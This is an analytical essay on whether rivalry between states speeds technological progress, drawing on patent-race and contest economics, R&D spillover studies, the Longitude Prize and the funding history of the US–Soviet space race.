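# Does Rivalry Speed Technological Progress? The Space Race, Empires, Exploration and AI

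## What counts as a net benefit

Competition between states is one of the oldest explanations for technological progress. In the popular version, rivalry took people to the Moon and across the oceans and gave Rome control of the Mediterranean, while a self-sufficient Chinese empire saw no need for the outside world and stagnated.

The argument relies mainly on four cases. In the space race, the United States and the Soviet Union competed from the late 1950s to reach space and then the Moon, where American astronauts landed in 1969. In the age of European exploration, which began in the fifteenth century, Portugal, Spain and later their northern competitors looked for sea routes, trade and territory overseas. Rome grew over several centuries from one Italian city among many into an empire surrounding the Mediterranean. Imperial China sent large fleets into the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth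 century and then ended the voyages, and popular accounts date its long stagnation from about that time.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr set out much of this argument in Reason's *Creative Forces* (1993), an essay on whether European integration might make the continent less inventive. He argues that rulers of competing states could not safely suppress new ideas, because a rival might adopt the idea or the inventor might emigrate, whereas late imperial China, which was "the world" to its own citizens, had no such check. He also describes a "Sputnik effect", the surge in American research after the Soviet satellite launch of 1957. Batson (2022), in *The virtues of competition among states*, also credits the Cold War with investment in space exploration and the internet. Politicians use the argument too. The Trump administration's 2025 plan for artificial intelligence, quoted in The Hill,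 calls for victory over rivals "just like we won the space race". Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) accepts that the nuclear and space races sparked innovation, but adds that the victories did not last long or mean much.

Both could be true at once. Whether a rivalry was worth having depends on what one compares it with and which effects one counts.

### Rivalry, race and counterfactual

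A rivalry is a lasting relationship in which each side judges its success by comparison with the other. This is narrower than competition, since two strangers can compete for a contract once and never think of each other again. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, in *The Psychology of Rivalry* (2010), argue that rivalry grows out of similarity and repeated contests, and that it makes winning feel more important than the prize alone would justify. They also allow that only one side may feel the rivalry. Among their examples is the medical device maker Boston Scientific, which bid harder for another company, Guidant, and overpaid for it, in large part because the competing bidder was its rival Johnson & Johnson.

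A race is a rivalry in which the reward depends on reaching a goal first. The Moon landing fits this definition well. Roman expansion mostly doesn't, because Rome fought its rivals for centuries without a set goal that one side could reach first. EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference entry on technology races, adds that such races are "winner-take-all", meaning the first team gets all or most of the benefits. Whether the first team does is an empirical question, and the answer varies a good deal between technologies.

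The counterfactual is what would have happened without the rivalry. Nobody can observe it, so historians have to construct it, which is hard even in favourable conditions. In the best-known attempt, Robert Fogel tested the view, once held by many economists, that railroads were indispensable to American growth. He asked how much more it would have cost to move the same goods without them. *In Memorium* (Costa, Goldin and Margo, 2013) gives his answer as 6 to 7 per cent of 1890 gross national product. The figure is fairly small because Americans had a good substitute in water transport. In Mexico, where the substitutes were poorer, railroads saved much more.

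Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, later reached a far larger estimate. They measured how productivity rose in counties that gained better access to markets, and they allowed for the fact that the economy was already using its inputs inefficiently. According to Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?*, American productivity in 1880 would have been about 3 per cent lower without railroads by Fogel's method and 25 per cent lower by Hornbeck and Rotemberg's. The estimates differ eightfold even though they cover one technology in one country with detailed census records, and anyone who offers a confident figure for a Europe without competing kingdoms has much less evidence to work with.

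### Four things called progress

When people say that rivalry speeds up progress, they may have any of these in mind:

- how soon a technology arrives
- whether it arrives at all
- which technologies people choose to develop
- how widely a technology spreads once it exists

A rivalry can help with one of these and do nothing for another, or make it worse. It can worsen the choice of technologies, for example, because it tends to pull money and talent toward whatever the rival is doing and away from other goals. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) describes the same trade-off among researchers. When many of them join a race, they may solve an important problem quickly, but they may also take too much effort away from everything else. Counting only what the race produced leaves out the research it displaced.

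How widely a technology spreads matters because it is worth little until people use it. Astronauts landed on the Moon only six times, between 1969 and 1972, while railroads changed what producers all over the United States could sell and where. That is why Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate is so large. A country can be the first to demonstrate a technology and still benefit less than one that adopts it later but more widely.

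Getting an innovation sooner is not always an improvement. Hopenhayn and Squintani, who model patent races, warn that firms may cut their research short and patent too early because they fear a competitor will patent first. The innovation is then less developed than it could have been.

### The accounting

These distinctions fit into one sum:

Net benefit = value of earlier arrival + value of what would never have existed − extra resources − expected harm

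Every term is the difference from what would have happened without the rivalry. "Extra resources" therefore means only the spending that the rivalry added, since people would have spent some of the programme's cost anyway. It includes what the losers spent, as well as duplication, which is spending by several competitors on the same result. Drug companies that pursue the same treatment, for example, often pay to test compounds that a competitor has already tested and abandoned. "Expected harm" is the size of each possible harm multiplied by how much the rivalry raises its probability.

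Suppose a technology is worth $10 billion a year to its users, and a race brings it five years sooner. The five extra years of use are worth $50 billion before discounting. If the race added $60 billion in costs, the net loss is $10 billion. If the competitors spend that money up front, discounting, which gives less weight to later gains and costs, makes the loss larger. At 5 per cent a year, the five extra years are worth about $43 billion, and the race would have to bring the technology forward by more than seven years to break even.

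If the technology would never have come without the race, the gain is every year of use. At $10 billion a year, thirty years of use are worth $300 billion before discounting, and an endless stream is worth $200 billion at a discount rate of 5 per cent. Both figures are well above the same $60 billion cost.

Usually nobody knows which of these situations they are in, so it helps to work out how likely it must be that the technology would never have come without the race for the race to break even. With the discounted figures above, that probability is about 11 per cent. Two people who agree on every cost can therefore disagree about whether the race was a net benefit, because one puts the probability at 5 per cent and the other at 20.

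There is some evidence on how often nobody else would ever have found an idea. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, concludes in *How common is independent discovery?* that a researcher faces a roughly 2 to 3 per cent chance that someone else will publish the same idea first. If that chance recurs every year after the researcher drops the idea, the odds that nobody publishes it in the next twenty years are 54 to 67 per cent. Important problems attract more people, which raises the chance. If it is 10 per cent a year, the odds that nobody publishes the idea in twenty years fall to 12 per cent.

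Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examines about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. Potter found that more than one inventor had worked in some way on 105 of them, and in 72 cases more than one succeeded or nearly did. Lesser inventions may well differ, but Potter notes that hardly anyone writes about them.

For a big goal that everyone can see, then, earlier arrival seems the better default assumption. But both pieces of research concern what happens when one inventor drops out and the others carry on, and ending a rivalry between states could remove every inventor's funding at once. It is most plausible that a technology would never arrive without the rivalry when its only customer is a government trying to outdo another. Such a technology may also be worth less to everybody else, which shrinks the gain from having it.

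The competitors have little reason to do this calculation. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, models a patent race in which each firm pays to improve its chances of a breakthrough by any given date, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Suppose the prize is the $200 billion technology and one firm gets there a year before the next. That firm collects $200 billion, but society gains only about $10 billion from having the technology a year early, because the next firm would have delivered it anyway. Whitmeyer proves that breakthroughs in this model come sooner than they would if a planner chose one common research plan for all the firms.

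That result depends on the winner capturing the full value of the discovery. In practice, much of the value of research goes to people who didn't pay for it. These benefits, called spillovers, push firms toward doing too little research. Which of the two effects is larger varies from case to case.

Expected harm is the hardest term to estimate. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, tried to estimate it for science as a whole by weighing gains in income and health against the danger that new biology will let more people engineer deadly viruses. The ordinary gains are large. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Faster science is still a net benefit if the new dangers add less than roughly 0.15 per cent a year to expected mortality and cannot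 end civilisation.

The possibility of ending civilisation can change whether faster science counts as a net benefit. Clancy used forecasts from a tournament of 170 people, half of them subject experts and half "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The experts' estimate of the annual risk of extinction was about 140 times that of the superforecasters. With the experts' estimate, faster science is a net harm in one version of the model for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' estimate, the future would have to be worth vastly more to produce the same result. A very small probability that no one can measure directly can therefore outweigh everything else in the calculation.

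Faster progress does not always add to the danger. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth makes each year riskier but also makes society rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner, so it lives through fewer dangerous years.

### Why famous cases mislead

The Moon landing and Columbus's voyage are a biased sample of rivalries, because people remember these races for their success. Competitors who spent heavily and got nothing leave much less of a record. Clancy makes the same complaint about lists of simultaneous discoveries, which show that such discoveries happen but not how common they are. To learn how often rivalry brings a net benefit, we would also need to count the rivalries that led nowhere and the progress people made without a rival.

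Famous examples of rivalry can be very different from typical ones. *When Rivalry Backfires* (Grad, Riedl and Kilduff, 2026) starts with celebrated pairs such as Bill Gates and Steve Jobs, who make rivalry look like a reliable spur. It then examines 16,846 programmers on a contest platform that assigns entrants to groups at random, so chance decided who faced familiar rivals. Programmers who met rivals did better on average, and the more skilled benefited more. But the less skilled did worse against rivals, as did programmers at risk of losing status. A study of champions alone would have missed this harm. Programmers are not states, but the same problem of choosing cases is probably worse in history, where few rivals are remembered.

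States also do not acquire rivals at random. Rivalry tends to occur alongside wealth, active markets and a strong scientific tradition, any of which could produce inventions without it. Causation may also run the other way, since a state has to be fairly rich before it can afford an ocean fleet or a space programme. Mokyr is more careful than many who repeat the argument, and lists capital, skills, motivation and well-functioning markets among the other things growth needs.

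*The Technological Activity and Competition*, which counts innovations in Europe and Asia by half-century, notes that Europe still lagged behind Asia in some respects until the seventeenth or eighteenth century. The popular version of China's history leaves this out. The National Interest's *Why Didn’t China Have an Industrial Revolution Before Europe Did?* says the empire turned inward and stagnated for 500 years because one emperor could impose the policy everywhere.

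*Foreign threats, technological progress and the rise and decline of Imperial China* comes closer to supporting the claim about rivalry. It starts from the premise that Chinese progress was intermittent, and its model links the periods of progress to the threat of war. The simulated economy builds up technology and public capital when threats are strong, and stays agrarian and stagnant when they are weak. A simulation can show that this mechanism might work, but it tells us much less about whether the mechanism explains what happened in China. And if the explanation is right, China was never simply an empire without rivals, since it faced strong threats in some periods.

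### Who gains and who pays

The net benefit also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose the winner of the race that lost $10 billion bears all the costs, gets all the benefits, and then uses the technology to seize $30 billion of land and goods from a neighbour. The winner is now $20 billion ahead, but the neighbour is $30 billion behind, so together they are still down $10 billion, not counting the deaths and destruction caused by the fighting. Plunder moves wealth without creating any, so a history of the winning nation can accurately report a gain even when the two peoples together lost. This matters a great deal for Rome and European exploration, but less for the Moon, which had no inhabitants to plunder.

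A positive total across everyone can hide who bore the losses. As Costa, Goldin and Margo recount, Fogel and Stanley Engerman later found that American slavery was profitable and made cotton cheaper, which eventually benefited consumers. Fogel did not take this as a defence of slavery, which was wrong because it denied enslaved people basic human rights, whatever its effect on output. Any account of the Spanish voyages should likewise include what the peoples of the Americas lost to conquest, even if everyone else gained more.

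## How a prize for coming first changes effort

The most direct way for a race to bring a technology sooner is to get more people working on it. Suppose a team has a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year, so it needs ten years on average. If a second team with the same chance works independently, the average wait until one of them succeeds falls to about five years, and a third team cuts it to about 3.3. A tenth team would save only about six weeks, but it would cost as much as the second if every team needs its own laboratory.

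How much time extra teams save depends heavily on how independent their attempts are. If all the teams try the same method and it fails, the extra teams save none. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, studied cases where firms' chances of success are partly linked and found that fewer firms compete as the link becomes stronger.

The timing of the costs matters too. Suppose a team costs $2 billion a year and everyone stops as soon as one team succeeds. One team working for ten years costs $20 billion. Two teams working for five years also cost $20 billion, so finishing five years earlier adds nothing to the total. Duplication is expensive when each team has to pay for something whether or not it wins, such as a laboratory, a test site or a factory.

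### The basic contest

In a contest, as economists use the word, spending more raises one's chance of winning a fixed prize. *The theory of contests*, a survey of these models, defines each competitor's payoff as the chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of the effort. In the simplest version, the chance is just one's share of the spending:

Chance of winning = own spending ÷ total spending

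Take two rivals and a prize of 100. If each spends 10, each has an even chance. One more unit of spending would raise a rival's chance from 50 to 52.4 per cent, which is worth 2.4, so both have a reason to spend more. They stop at 25 each, where another unit would buy slightly less than one unit's worth of extra chance. For n equal rivals, the same reasoning gives:

Total spending = prize × (n − 1) ÷ n

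For a prize worth 100, total spending is 50 with two rivals, 67 with three and 90 with ten. Each rival spends less as the number of rivals grows (25, then 22, then 9), but the total rises.

Rivalry raises spending further if, as Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw argue, it makes winning feel more important than the prize would justify. If a prize is worth 100 to an outsider but each of two rivals feels that winning is worth 200, they will spend 100 between them, which is the prize's full value to the outsider. If they spend more than that, together they would have been richer if neither had competed.

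Whether this spending is wasted depends on what it does besides picking the winner. When two kings fight over an existing province, the cost of their armies reduces what they gain between them. The economic historian Philip Hoffman starts his model of European warfare from such a contest and adds that armies can learn from fighting.

When the prize is for a discovery, spending also affects when the discovery is made. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979), one of the earliest formal models of a patent race, separates this effect from the effect on who wins. A firm's chance of having won by a certain date is its share of total effort multiplied by the chance that anyone has succeeded by then. The share determines only who wins, so one firm's gain is another's loss, while total effort determines how soon the invention comes, which is what matters to the rest of society. The formula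 does not include the harm a hasty winner could do to the losers, which models of races toward advanced AI add.

### Too many runners

In Loury's model, identical firms each pay up front to improve their chances of an early discovery, and the first to succeed takes the prize. As more firms join, each spends less, but total effort rises and the invention arrives sooner. Loury also found that, for any given number of firms, each spends too much because it ignores how its effort lowers the others' chances of winning. Too many firms also enter, because a firm joins whenever its expected winnings cover its costs, even if most of those winnings would otherwise have gone to firms already in the race.

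To see how large this waste might be, suppose the teams described above are pursuing the $200 billion technology from the earlier examples, the discount rate is again 5 per cent, and each team costs $20 billion at the start. A second team brings the technology sooner, which adds about $27 billion in expected value, more than the team costs. A third adds only $11 billion, so two teams are best, with a net value of $120 billion. But if the first team to succeed collects the full $200 billion, up to nine teams can enter and each still expect a profit. With nine teams, the average wait drops from five years to a little over one, and the net value drops to less than $10 billion.

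The race brings the technology almost four years sooner, as its supporters expect, but it still destroys most of the gain.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also conclude that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. They add that the market may combine research that is too fast with too little risk-taking. It's not obvious that the point about risk holds in general. In *Innovation*, a review of the economic research, Bryan and Williams (2021) point out that only high-risk research can win a contest where the winner takes all. They describe work by Gross on logo design competitions, where designers with a high chance of winning submitted conventional designs and designers who expected to gain little made less effort. An intermediate level of competition produced the most creative work.

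The results also change if firms must keep paying for research until somebody wins, as in a model by Lee and Wilde that Vickers compares with Loury's. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm works harder when more rivals enter. With free entry, progress costs more than it needs to in both models, because Loury's has too many laboratories, each too small to be efficient, and Lee and Wilde's has laboratories that work faster than is economical.

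A planner should still allow some duplication because, as *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts, it raises the chance that somebody succeeds, although competing firms may duplicate far more than is worthwhile. Overlapping projects are also rarely identical. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, models firms that choose among many possible projects, and finds that a merger reduces both duplication and the variety of projects that firms develop. If nobody knows in advance which approach will work, losing variety could easily do more harm than the duplication did.

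### Leaders and laggards

In the models so far, competitors choose their effort at the start and stick to it. Vickers observes that these are not really races, because in a race it matters how far each runner has already got. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers let competitors respond to each other along the way. In their main model the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows.

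In a small example from Vickers's thesis, two firms race to complete three stages of research for a prize, set here at 100. The harder a firm works, the sooner it is likely to finish its current stage.

| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (tied) | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 1 and 1 (tied) | 67 | 67 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 38 | 25 | 80% |
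| 1 and 3 | 17 | 7 | 94% |

The firms' combined effort peaks when they are tied with one stage left. It is less than a fifth of that peak when the leader has one stage left and the follower has three, because the follower has largely given up and the leader, no longer under pressure, slows down. If this is right, a rivalry speeds up progress mainly while it is close, and a decisive lead can remove much of the benefit.

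According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny head start should make a follower drop out if the leader can be sure of staying in front until the end, but a follower with some chance of pulling ahead competes vigorously. A race should therefore stay competitive for longer when an unexpected idea can make the leader's work obsolete than when progress comes from steadily accumulating equipment and experience.

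Vickers also considers a race in which one side gains nothing from the technology and only wants to stop the other from getting it. An established monopolist might do this to keep a new firm out of its market. Such a defender has a strategic advantage and can sometimes deter a challenger that is better placed in every other respect, which could leave society without the invention. There is some evidence that firms suppress competing research. Bryan and Williams report a study by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma of drug company acquisitions, which found that development was almost 30 per cent less likely to continue when the acquired drug competed with one of the buyer's own.

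Laboratory tests support only part of this theory. In an experiment also called *Racing with uncertainty*, tied players invested more as they approached the end. But leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close behind, and the race did not become a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025) found in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* that average effort was highest among tied players. People seem to work hardest in close races, as the theory predicts, but they don't give up as readily as it predicts.

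### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found the same difference between close rivals and laggards in *Competition and Innovation*, the best-known study of the subject across industries. They found that innovation first rises and then falls as competition between sellers increases, forming an upside-down U.

To illustrate their explanation, suppose a firm with better technology than its only competitor earns 10, and the competitor earns nothing. If the two have equal technology and avoid undercutting each other, they earn 5 each, so either would gain 5 by pulling ahead. If they compete fiercely on price instead, they earn nothing, and either would gain 10 by pulling ahead. Stronger competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate. But it gives a laggard less reason, because its immediate gain from catching up falls from 5 to nothing.

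Which effect is larger depends on how many industries are level, and competition changes that number. When competition is weak, laggards catch up quickly and level firms have little reason to break away, so most industries are level and more competition helps. When competition is intense, level firms break away quickly and laggards are slow to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a laggard, and more competition discourages the laggards more than it motivates anyone else.

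Aghion and colleagues tested this with 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. The curve relating innovation to competition peaked near the middle of the range, at margins of about 5 per cent. Because innovation can also affect competition, they used policy changes, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, that altered competition for reasons largely unrelated to innovation in those industries. The curve barely changed. It was also steeper in industries where firms had similar technology, as the model predicts.

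Later evidence is much less consistent. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, used data on American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship instead of an inverted U. Gelman (2025), in *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"* (accepted by a journal in January 2026), reanalyzed the British data. The inverted U held up, but it is sensitive to the assumption that all industries follow the same curve. That is a serious weakness for anyone trying to find the ideal amount of competition in a particular industry.

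The evidence supports the mechanism more strongly than the curve. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues report laboratory experiments in which stronger competition made firms that were level with their rivals invest more in research. It made lagging firms invest less, particularly when they had little time left.

Studies of trade have linked competition to both less and more innovation. Bryan and Williams cite work by Autor and colleagues in which American firms that faced more competition from Chinese imports did less research and produced fewer patents. *More Competition, Better Products* (Davison 2025) found that large tariff cuts led firms to patent more new products but had no average effect on patents for production processes.

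In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's theory, competition to sell products reduces innovation, while competition in research increases it. Two findings in Bryan and Williams's review fit this theory fairly well. Kang found that members of American price-fixing cartels filed 48 per cent more patents while the cartel lasted than similar firms outside it. Lampe and Moser found that firms did less research when they pooled their patents. The cartel members could still expect to profit from being ahead, while the firms in a patent pool had less to gain from their own discoveries. Bryan and Williams conclude that almost nothing holds across all industries, except that firms innovate little when they would earn about as much without innovating.

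### Private and social returns

When one firm does research, another may learn from the results, and it may also lose customers to the new product. Finding out whether spillovers outweigh the waste of racing requires separating these two effects.

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated two effects of other firms' research, the benefit of learning from it and the loss of business to it, by measuring two kinds of closeness between American firms. Firms are close in technology if they patent the same sorts of inventions, and close in products if they sell in the same industries. The two measures often differ. For example, a better way to turn a liquid into a spray could help both a drug company and a maker of mosquito repellent, which don't compete for customers. Research by firms with similar technology should therefore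 mainly show the benefit of learning, and research by firms with similar products should mainly show the loss of business. To identify the effect of spillovers, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered how much research firms did.

Spillovers were much larger. The estimated return on additional research was 55.0 per cent a year for society and 20.7 per cent for the firm that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and nearly three times as many firms, and estimated 57.7 per cent for society and 13.6 per cent for the firm. Society's return was about 2.7 times the firm's in the original study and 4.2 times in the update.

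In the newer figures, a firm that adds a dollar to its stock of research gains about 14 cents of output a year. By Lucking and colleagues' formula, roughly 10 of those cents are business taken from competitors, and fewer than 4 are new output. Other firms with similar technology gain about 54 cents. Most of the firm's own reward comes from beating its rivals, as race theory suggests, but the research is worth far more to everyone else than to the firm. The 10-cent figure assumes that half of the damage to competitors' market value comes from lost output and half from lower prices.

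The update also measures more directly how firms react to rivals, and rivals do seem to spur each other to spend more on research. When the research stock of a firm's product competitors is 10 per cent larger, the firm's own research spending relative to sales is about 5 per cent higher. But the firm also produces slightly fewer well-cited patents for a given stock of its own research. Lucking and colleagues suggest that competitors' research makes patenting less worthwhile.

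These returns are approximate, partly because the calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and have the same links to other firms. But a different method gives a similar overall picture. Bryan and Williams report that Jones and Summers used growth in the whole economy to estimate a social return of 20 per cent or more, even after several downward adjustments.

For ordinary commercial research, this is good evidence that firms do too little and that rivalry that makes them do more will usually help. But the average doesn't apply to every race. In the example with nine teams, if society gained three times as much from the technology while the winner still collected $200 billion, the best number of teams would rise only from two to three, and nine would still enter. Large spillovers are therefore a much stronger reason to start research that nobody is doing than to add another team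 to a crowded field. Spillovers also depend on other people being able to learn from the work, which governments often prevent when the research is military.

### Races without enemies

A government can start a race between competitors who aren't enemies by announcing a reward and setting the rules. Britain did this with the Longitude Act of 1714, when sailors had no reliable way to work out how far east or west they were. Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to within one degree of longitude, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree.

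Competitors pursued two different solutions. The clockmaker John Harrison built timekeepers that kept the time of a home port throughout a voyage, so that sailors could compare it with local time. Astronomers tried to work out the time from the Moon's position. Both methods eventually worked, and the commissioners who ran the scheme paid for both. Harrison's fourth timekeeper lost only about five seconds on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62. The commissioners wanted more proof, and Harrison received £10,000 in 1765 and a further £8,750 from Parliament in 1773, almost sixty years after the Act.

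The solution came slowly for a race, and the reward was not Harrison's only support, since the commissioners also gave him money to continue his work. It is hard to say how much later a solution would have come without the prize. Britain wanted one partly for its navy, so international rivalry was still a background factor even though the competitors themselves were not at war.

A prize of this kind has a clear advantage over the races described earlier, because the sponsor can choose a reward that reflects the value of getting the technology sooner instead of letting the winner collect everything the technology is worth. But the sponsor has to know what to ask for. Bryan and Williams note that patents avoid this problem by tying the inventor's reward to sales, so no official has to estimate an invention's value in advance. Longitude suited a prize unusually well, because everyone knew what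 a solution would have to do and a sea voyage could test it.

The sponsor can also insist that the winner share the result. Before paying the £10,000, the commissioners made Harrison explain how the timekeeper worked. They then hired another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, to copy it, and James Cook took the copy on his second voyage to the Pacific.

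## The US–Soviet space race

Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon, is probably the clearest case of a rivalry increasing public spending. The United States had no civilian space agency in 1957, but by 1966 it was spending more than 4 per cent of its federal budget on one, mainly to reach a goal with little military or commercial use.

### From Sputnik to the Moon goal

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed 84 kilograms and carried little more than a radio transmitter and a battery that lasted three weeks. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart, 2022) finds that American leaders learned almost nothing new about Soviet military power from Sputnik. The Soviets had announced a long-range missile 38 days earlier, and American experts thought the missile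 was inaccurate. A senior aide to President Dwight Eisenhower later said the United States could easily have launched a satellite first with missiles it already had. There is even some evidence that Eisenhower saw an advantage in coming second, because Sputnik's path over other countries set a useful precedent for the spy satellites that the CIA was secretly developing.

Alarm spread anyway, though more among politicians and journalists than the public. In a Gallup poll that month, only half of respondents were surprised that the Soviets had launched a satellite first. On 6 December, an American Vanguard rocket carrying a satellite exploded on live television two seconds after liftoff. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, held well-publicised hearings on the country's lack of preparation, and one of his aides predicted that the issue could ruin the Republicans.

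Eisenhower thought a space race would be wasteful but gradually gave way. He asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion to speed up missile programmes, and admitted that two-thirds of it was more to steady public opinion than to meet a real need. In 1958 he also backed a new civilian agency, NASA, although the armed forces already had their own space programme.

John F. Kennedy made declining American prestige a central theme of the 1960 presidential election. On 12 April 1961, three months after Kennedy took office, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and within days an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy asked for a space project with dramatic results that the United States could win. NASA could answer quickly because, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, it had been considering a crewed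 Moon landing since 1959. On 25 May, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

Kennedy's choice of a Moon landing as the goal was shrewd. The Soviets had more powerful rockets, so they were likely to win any race that finished soon. A Moon landing needed a far larger rocket than either side had, so the Soviet lead mattered much less. In the race models described earlier, competitors work hardest when they are level, and choosing a distant goal in effect brought the two sides closer to level.

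### Racing for prestige

Barnhart calls the space race a prestige race, one that states run mainly for their standing in the eyes of others. In an arms race, a state builds weapons because a rival's weapons make it less safe. It can benefit from a secret weapon, and it may be content with enough weapons to deter an attack. Prestige, by contrast, depends on what people think everyone else believes. A state that wants it needs an achievement that few others can match and that people around the world will notice and understand. The leading state usually has to look superior, because being seen as equal would be a loss.

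This can badly distort the choice of technology. Barnhart mentions fifteenth-century rulers who competed to build the most powerful cannon and ended up with guns too big to move with their armies. By 1960 the United States had launched more satellites than the Soviet Union, with better instruments, but few people outside science were impressed. Kennedy complained to advisers that everybody said America led the world with a $125 million scientific instrument at Stanford, and then couldn't remember what it was. (It was a particle accelerator.)

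In a tense meeting in 1962, the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation wanted to balance the Moon landing against work with more scientific value. Kennedy insisted that other projects, including satellite technology and weather-forecasting instruments, should wait until Apollo succeeded. He told them that because "I am not that interested in space", only beating the Soviets could justify the cost.

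The two kinds of race also begin differently. A state threatened by new weapons has good reason to respond at once. A leading state has less reason to chase prestige until a country close behind it does something spectacular in a field where the leader considers itself the best. The leader then tends to respond late and spend too much. Barnhart sees the same pattern in the 1890s, when Britain was reluctant to compete for more African colonies until France nearly doubled its holdings, and then joined in wholeheartedly.

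It is uncertain how general the pattern is, because Barnhart relies mostly on one race and examines only the American side in detail. Motives were also mixed, since a rocket that can launch a satellite can often carry a warhead. But the private record is fairly convincing evidence that prestige motivated Apollo. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who had good reason to emphasise military uses, advised that achievements in space brought prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal.

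### Money that depended on a rival

Congress authorised NASA to spend $331 million in 1959, $964 million in 1961 and $5.25 billion in 1965, according to the official *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. The amount grew more than fivefold in the four years after Kennedy set the goal. NASA's share of all federal spending peaked in 1966. The figures up to 2000 come from Kantor and Whalley's working paper *Moonshot* (2023), and the last from New Space Economy, which cites a budget guide by The Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration.

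| Period | NASA's share of federal spending |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.9% |
| 1966 | 4.4% |
| 1970 | 1.9% |
| 1975–2000 | about 0.75–1% |
| Since the 2010s | about 0.3–0.4% |

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, which The Planetary Society puts at about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Adding the robotic Moon probes and Gemini, the crewed flights that prepared for Apollo, brings the total to $338 billion.

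Without the race, the $300 billion spent on Apollo would not necessarily have gone to better research. Kennedy considered other ways to restore American prestige, including foreign aid, medicine and desalination, but concluded that Congress would not fund them on the same scale. Some of the money would still have gone to other public programmes, as Kennedy complained in the 1962 meeting, and the engineers who worked on Apollo would have found other work.

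A year later, in a speech to the United Nations on 20 September 1963, Kennedy proposed that the two countries go to the Moon together, and asked why the first flight should be a matter of national competition. The proposal is consistent with what he had said in private, though it looks like a reversal. If his purpose was to avoid a humiliating defeat, a shared landing could achieve that too, probably at lower cost to each country. The Soviet government did not take up the offer, and Kennedy was assassinated two months later.

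Congress responded by forbidding NASA to spend money on a joint landing without its consent. This is about as close as we can get to seeing how Congress would have funded a Moon landing without a rival. Legislators who had funded the race were reluctant to fund the same trip with the Soviets. This was only one vote, on a proposal without a detailed plan, and cooperation can also attract money, as it later did for the International Space Station. But the vote suggests that much of Apollo's funding depended on having an opponent.

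NASA's later budgets also suggest that a race with a finishing line gives a government very little reason to continue after reaching it. By 1970 the agency's annual funding was almost 30 per cent below its 1965 peak, even before adjusting for inflation. Part of the fall was natural, because development spending comes before flights, and the Vietnam War was competing for money. But funding did not recover when those pressures eased. NASA cancelled three planned landings and explained in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more funds.

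### What the contracts did for the economy

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) measures how NASA's contracts affected American manufacturing between 1947 and 1992, whereas most claims about Apollo's wider benefits just list inventions.

NASA was in a hurry and chose contractors that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway, so Kantor and Whalley could not measure its effect by comparing those contractors' growth with that of other companies. They needed a list of the technologies spaceflight requires, drawn up without reference to NASA's choices, and they found one in declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme. They compared the scientific terms in those reports with the text of American patents from before 1958. The matches showed which industries in which counties had been working on technologies needed for spaceflight before the race began.

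The next step was to make three comparisons at once: before and after the race began, between places with many matches and places with few, and between space industries and all others. In an invented example, suppose that electronics output grew by 60 per cent in places with many matches and 30 per cent in places with few, while output in industries that NASA hardly used grew by 25 and 20 per cent. The well-matched places had a 30-point advantage in electronics, but 5 points of that probably reflect a general advantage unrelated to space. The remaining 25 points are the estimated effect of the space race.

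The 2023 version used data from ten manufacturing censuses, covering 19 broad industries in 86 urban counties. Two of those industries, electronics and transport equipment (which includes aircraft), received 89 per cent of the contract money. Before 1958, manufacturing in the well-matched places followed much the same trend as elsewhere, so the later difference is unlikely to be a continuation of an earlier one.

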